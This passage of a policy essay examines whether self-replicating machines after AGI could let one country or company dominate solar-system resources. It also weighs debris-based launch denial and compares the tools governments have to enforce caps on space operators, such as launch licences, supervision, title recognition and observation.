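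The size of the advantage depends on how fast the machines multiply. Stone cites a 2013 paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that a swarm would take about 36 years to build. Their estimate in effect assumed a doubling time of five years. At that rate, a country with a one-year head start would have 15% more capacity than its rival. If capacity doubled every year, it would have twice as much, and if it doubled every month, about 4,000 times as much. Stone imagines that building a collector might take days or weeks after AGI, but has not published the model behind the forecast.

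Tom Davidson replied to Stone that so much growth is still possible on Earth that the contest might end before anyone needed to go to space, and Stone accepts that possibility. Another reply is that any country with self-copying machines would start using them at once, so even a one-year gap might never open. It is also hard to believe that anyone could secretly develop machines able to build an industry in deep space, because the research alone would be a larger effort than Apollo.

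Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how space resources could add to a country's lead. If a country with 60% of the world economy could take only 60% of the solar system, its relative position would stay the same. Space would make it dominant only if one country could take nearly everything, and the essay leaves open whether that is possible. But a country that was already far ahead could use space to make its lead permanent. If better technology had raised its share of world output to 90%, others could eventually copy the technology, but they could not catch up in resources if the leader had by then taken 90% of the solar system.

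Getting that far ahead would be difficult. A country with less than half the world economy could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another. Even a country with more than half would have to stop its companies from selling technology that rivals could copy. Forethought thinks a single country could get that far ahead only with a large, well-coordinated effort, and that an American-led group of allies is the most likely to try.

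One company could outgrow everyone else only under stronger assumptions. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To overtake the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, the company would have to double its machinery every month. If it doubled once a year, the company would end the nine months with less than $2 trillion. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely so soon after AGI, but said in a later note that it is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

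A first mover might also try to stop others from launching by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) concludes that this would be difficult, because a rocket on its way to deep space crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes. At today's debris levels, about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. In a nearly worst-case chain reaction of accidental collisions, about 78% of launches would still succeed, raising the cost of each successful launch by 28%. Deliberately releasing very large amounts of fine debris would be more dangerous, especially if whoever released it already had a self-sustaining base beyond Earth. But launching thousands of tons of it quickly or in secret would be difficult, so other states could probably monitor a ban.

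Some experts doubt that being first to the Moon would bring much power. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) describes a debate in which Bleddyn Bowen of Leicester University saw little economic or military advantage in projects near the Moon, partly because of the logistics. The other side argued that the US Space Force would one day have to protect a thriving economy there. Bowen's doubts are more plausible for the next decade than for a future with self-replicating machines.

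A permanent lead over the whole solar system seems possible only if machines multiply much faster than rivals can respond, but a state or company could gain a lasting advantage at the best polar sites without such fast growth. A cap on sites per holder and a reserve for latecomers would limit that advantage. They would also lower *q* in the game, because a rival that can still reach good sites can still retaliate.

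### Who could stop an operator?

Governments can enforce rules against companies more easily than against one another. The table compares five means of enforcement before and after production moves off Earth.

| Means | While most parts come from Earth | Once machines in space make most of their own parts |
|---|---|---|
| State authorisation | Strong, if the company's government is willing | Still reaches owners and staff on Earth |
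| Launch licences | Strong | Weaker, but useful while plants need some imports |
| Refusal to recognise title | Works on material for sale | Little effect on material the operator uses itself |
| Market access | Works on companies that need buyers or suppliers | Works only on trade with Earth |
| Observation | Good on the Moon, poor at asteroids | Good wherever other states have their own craft |

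Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires each state to supervise its companies continuously, including after launch. American law reflects this duty, since the 2015 statute promotes the right to recover space resources "subject to authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government", as Riordan and colleagues note. A government could therefore make permission to operate conditional on respecting a cap, though the United States would need new legislation to apply a cap to every company.

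A government may not want to use this power. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) argues that states are lenient with their leading space companies because restraining them could help a rival state. In 2025 SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass that reached orbit worldwide and 94% of the American total. When President Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts that year, the company's chief executive threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the US government off from the International Space Station.

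Marcuzzi and Terzi compare fast-moving space companies to the East India Company, which Britain left largely unregulated for fear of falling behind competitors. Britain took over the company's territories only in 1858, after famine and fiscal crisis. The comparison is about a state's dependence on one company, so it doesn't matter that the Moon has no people to govern. Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that governments will weaken their own leading companies. They suggest setting conditions through public contracts instead, since space companies still rely heavily on government customers. Before a supplier builds a lunar plant, NASA could require it to publish its output and share data.

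Launch licences are the strongest tool at first, because every machine has to be launched from Earth. Because SpaceX is so dominant, the United States could block most of the world's launch capacity by itself, though this would hurt its own industry. If machines on the Moon made 95% of each new plant by mass, the same number of launches would support twenty times as much construction. But an industry that doubled every year would cancel that gain in a little over four years and then need as many launches as before. Launch controls would permanently lose their force only if the share imported from Earth kept falling.

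If a government refuses to recognise a company's title to the ice or metal it extracts, that government's courts will not protect anyone who buys it. Banks, insurers and careful buyers would then avoid the company. This would hurt a firm that sells platinum or helium-3 on Earth, much as trade limits hurt countries outside the Montreal Protocol. It would hardly affect an operator that used its own metal to build more machines.

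A company's owners, staff and bank accounts will probably still be on Earth even after its production has moved to space, so its home government could fine it, seize its assets or prosecute its managers. These penalties would lose force if the company's business in space became worth more than anything it had left on Earth, or if another country gave it shelter. They would not work at all against a government that had broken its own promise.

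Large operations would remain visible because the heat from a big plant can be seen in infrared. Private satellites add to the monitoring. Whitman Cobb, in *The Many Restraints of Commercial Space*, argues that commercial systems make activity more transparent, and that governments may face political consequences when the public learns what they have done. But UK Defence Journal's *UK must prepare for orbital warfare, think tank warns* reports that the number of active satellites has grown from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in five years, and that crowding gives hostile states more chances to hide. This crowding is in Earth orbit, so it could hide outbound cargo but not a mine on the Moon.

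Seeing an object is also easier than proving its purpose. Experts are still working out how to verify the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in space, and the Secure World Foundation and two other institutes held a dialogue on the problem in May 2026. A large array of solar panels beside an asteroid could power a lawful mine or be the start of a much larger project.

Telescopes on Earth cannot see an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, so states would need spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system to watch it. The parties to the framework treaty could use it to fund a few jointly owned spacecraft and share the data with every party at the same time. The spacecraft would have to launch years before the first large mine opened, because some asteroids take years to reach.
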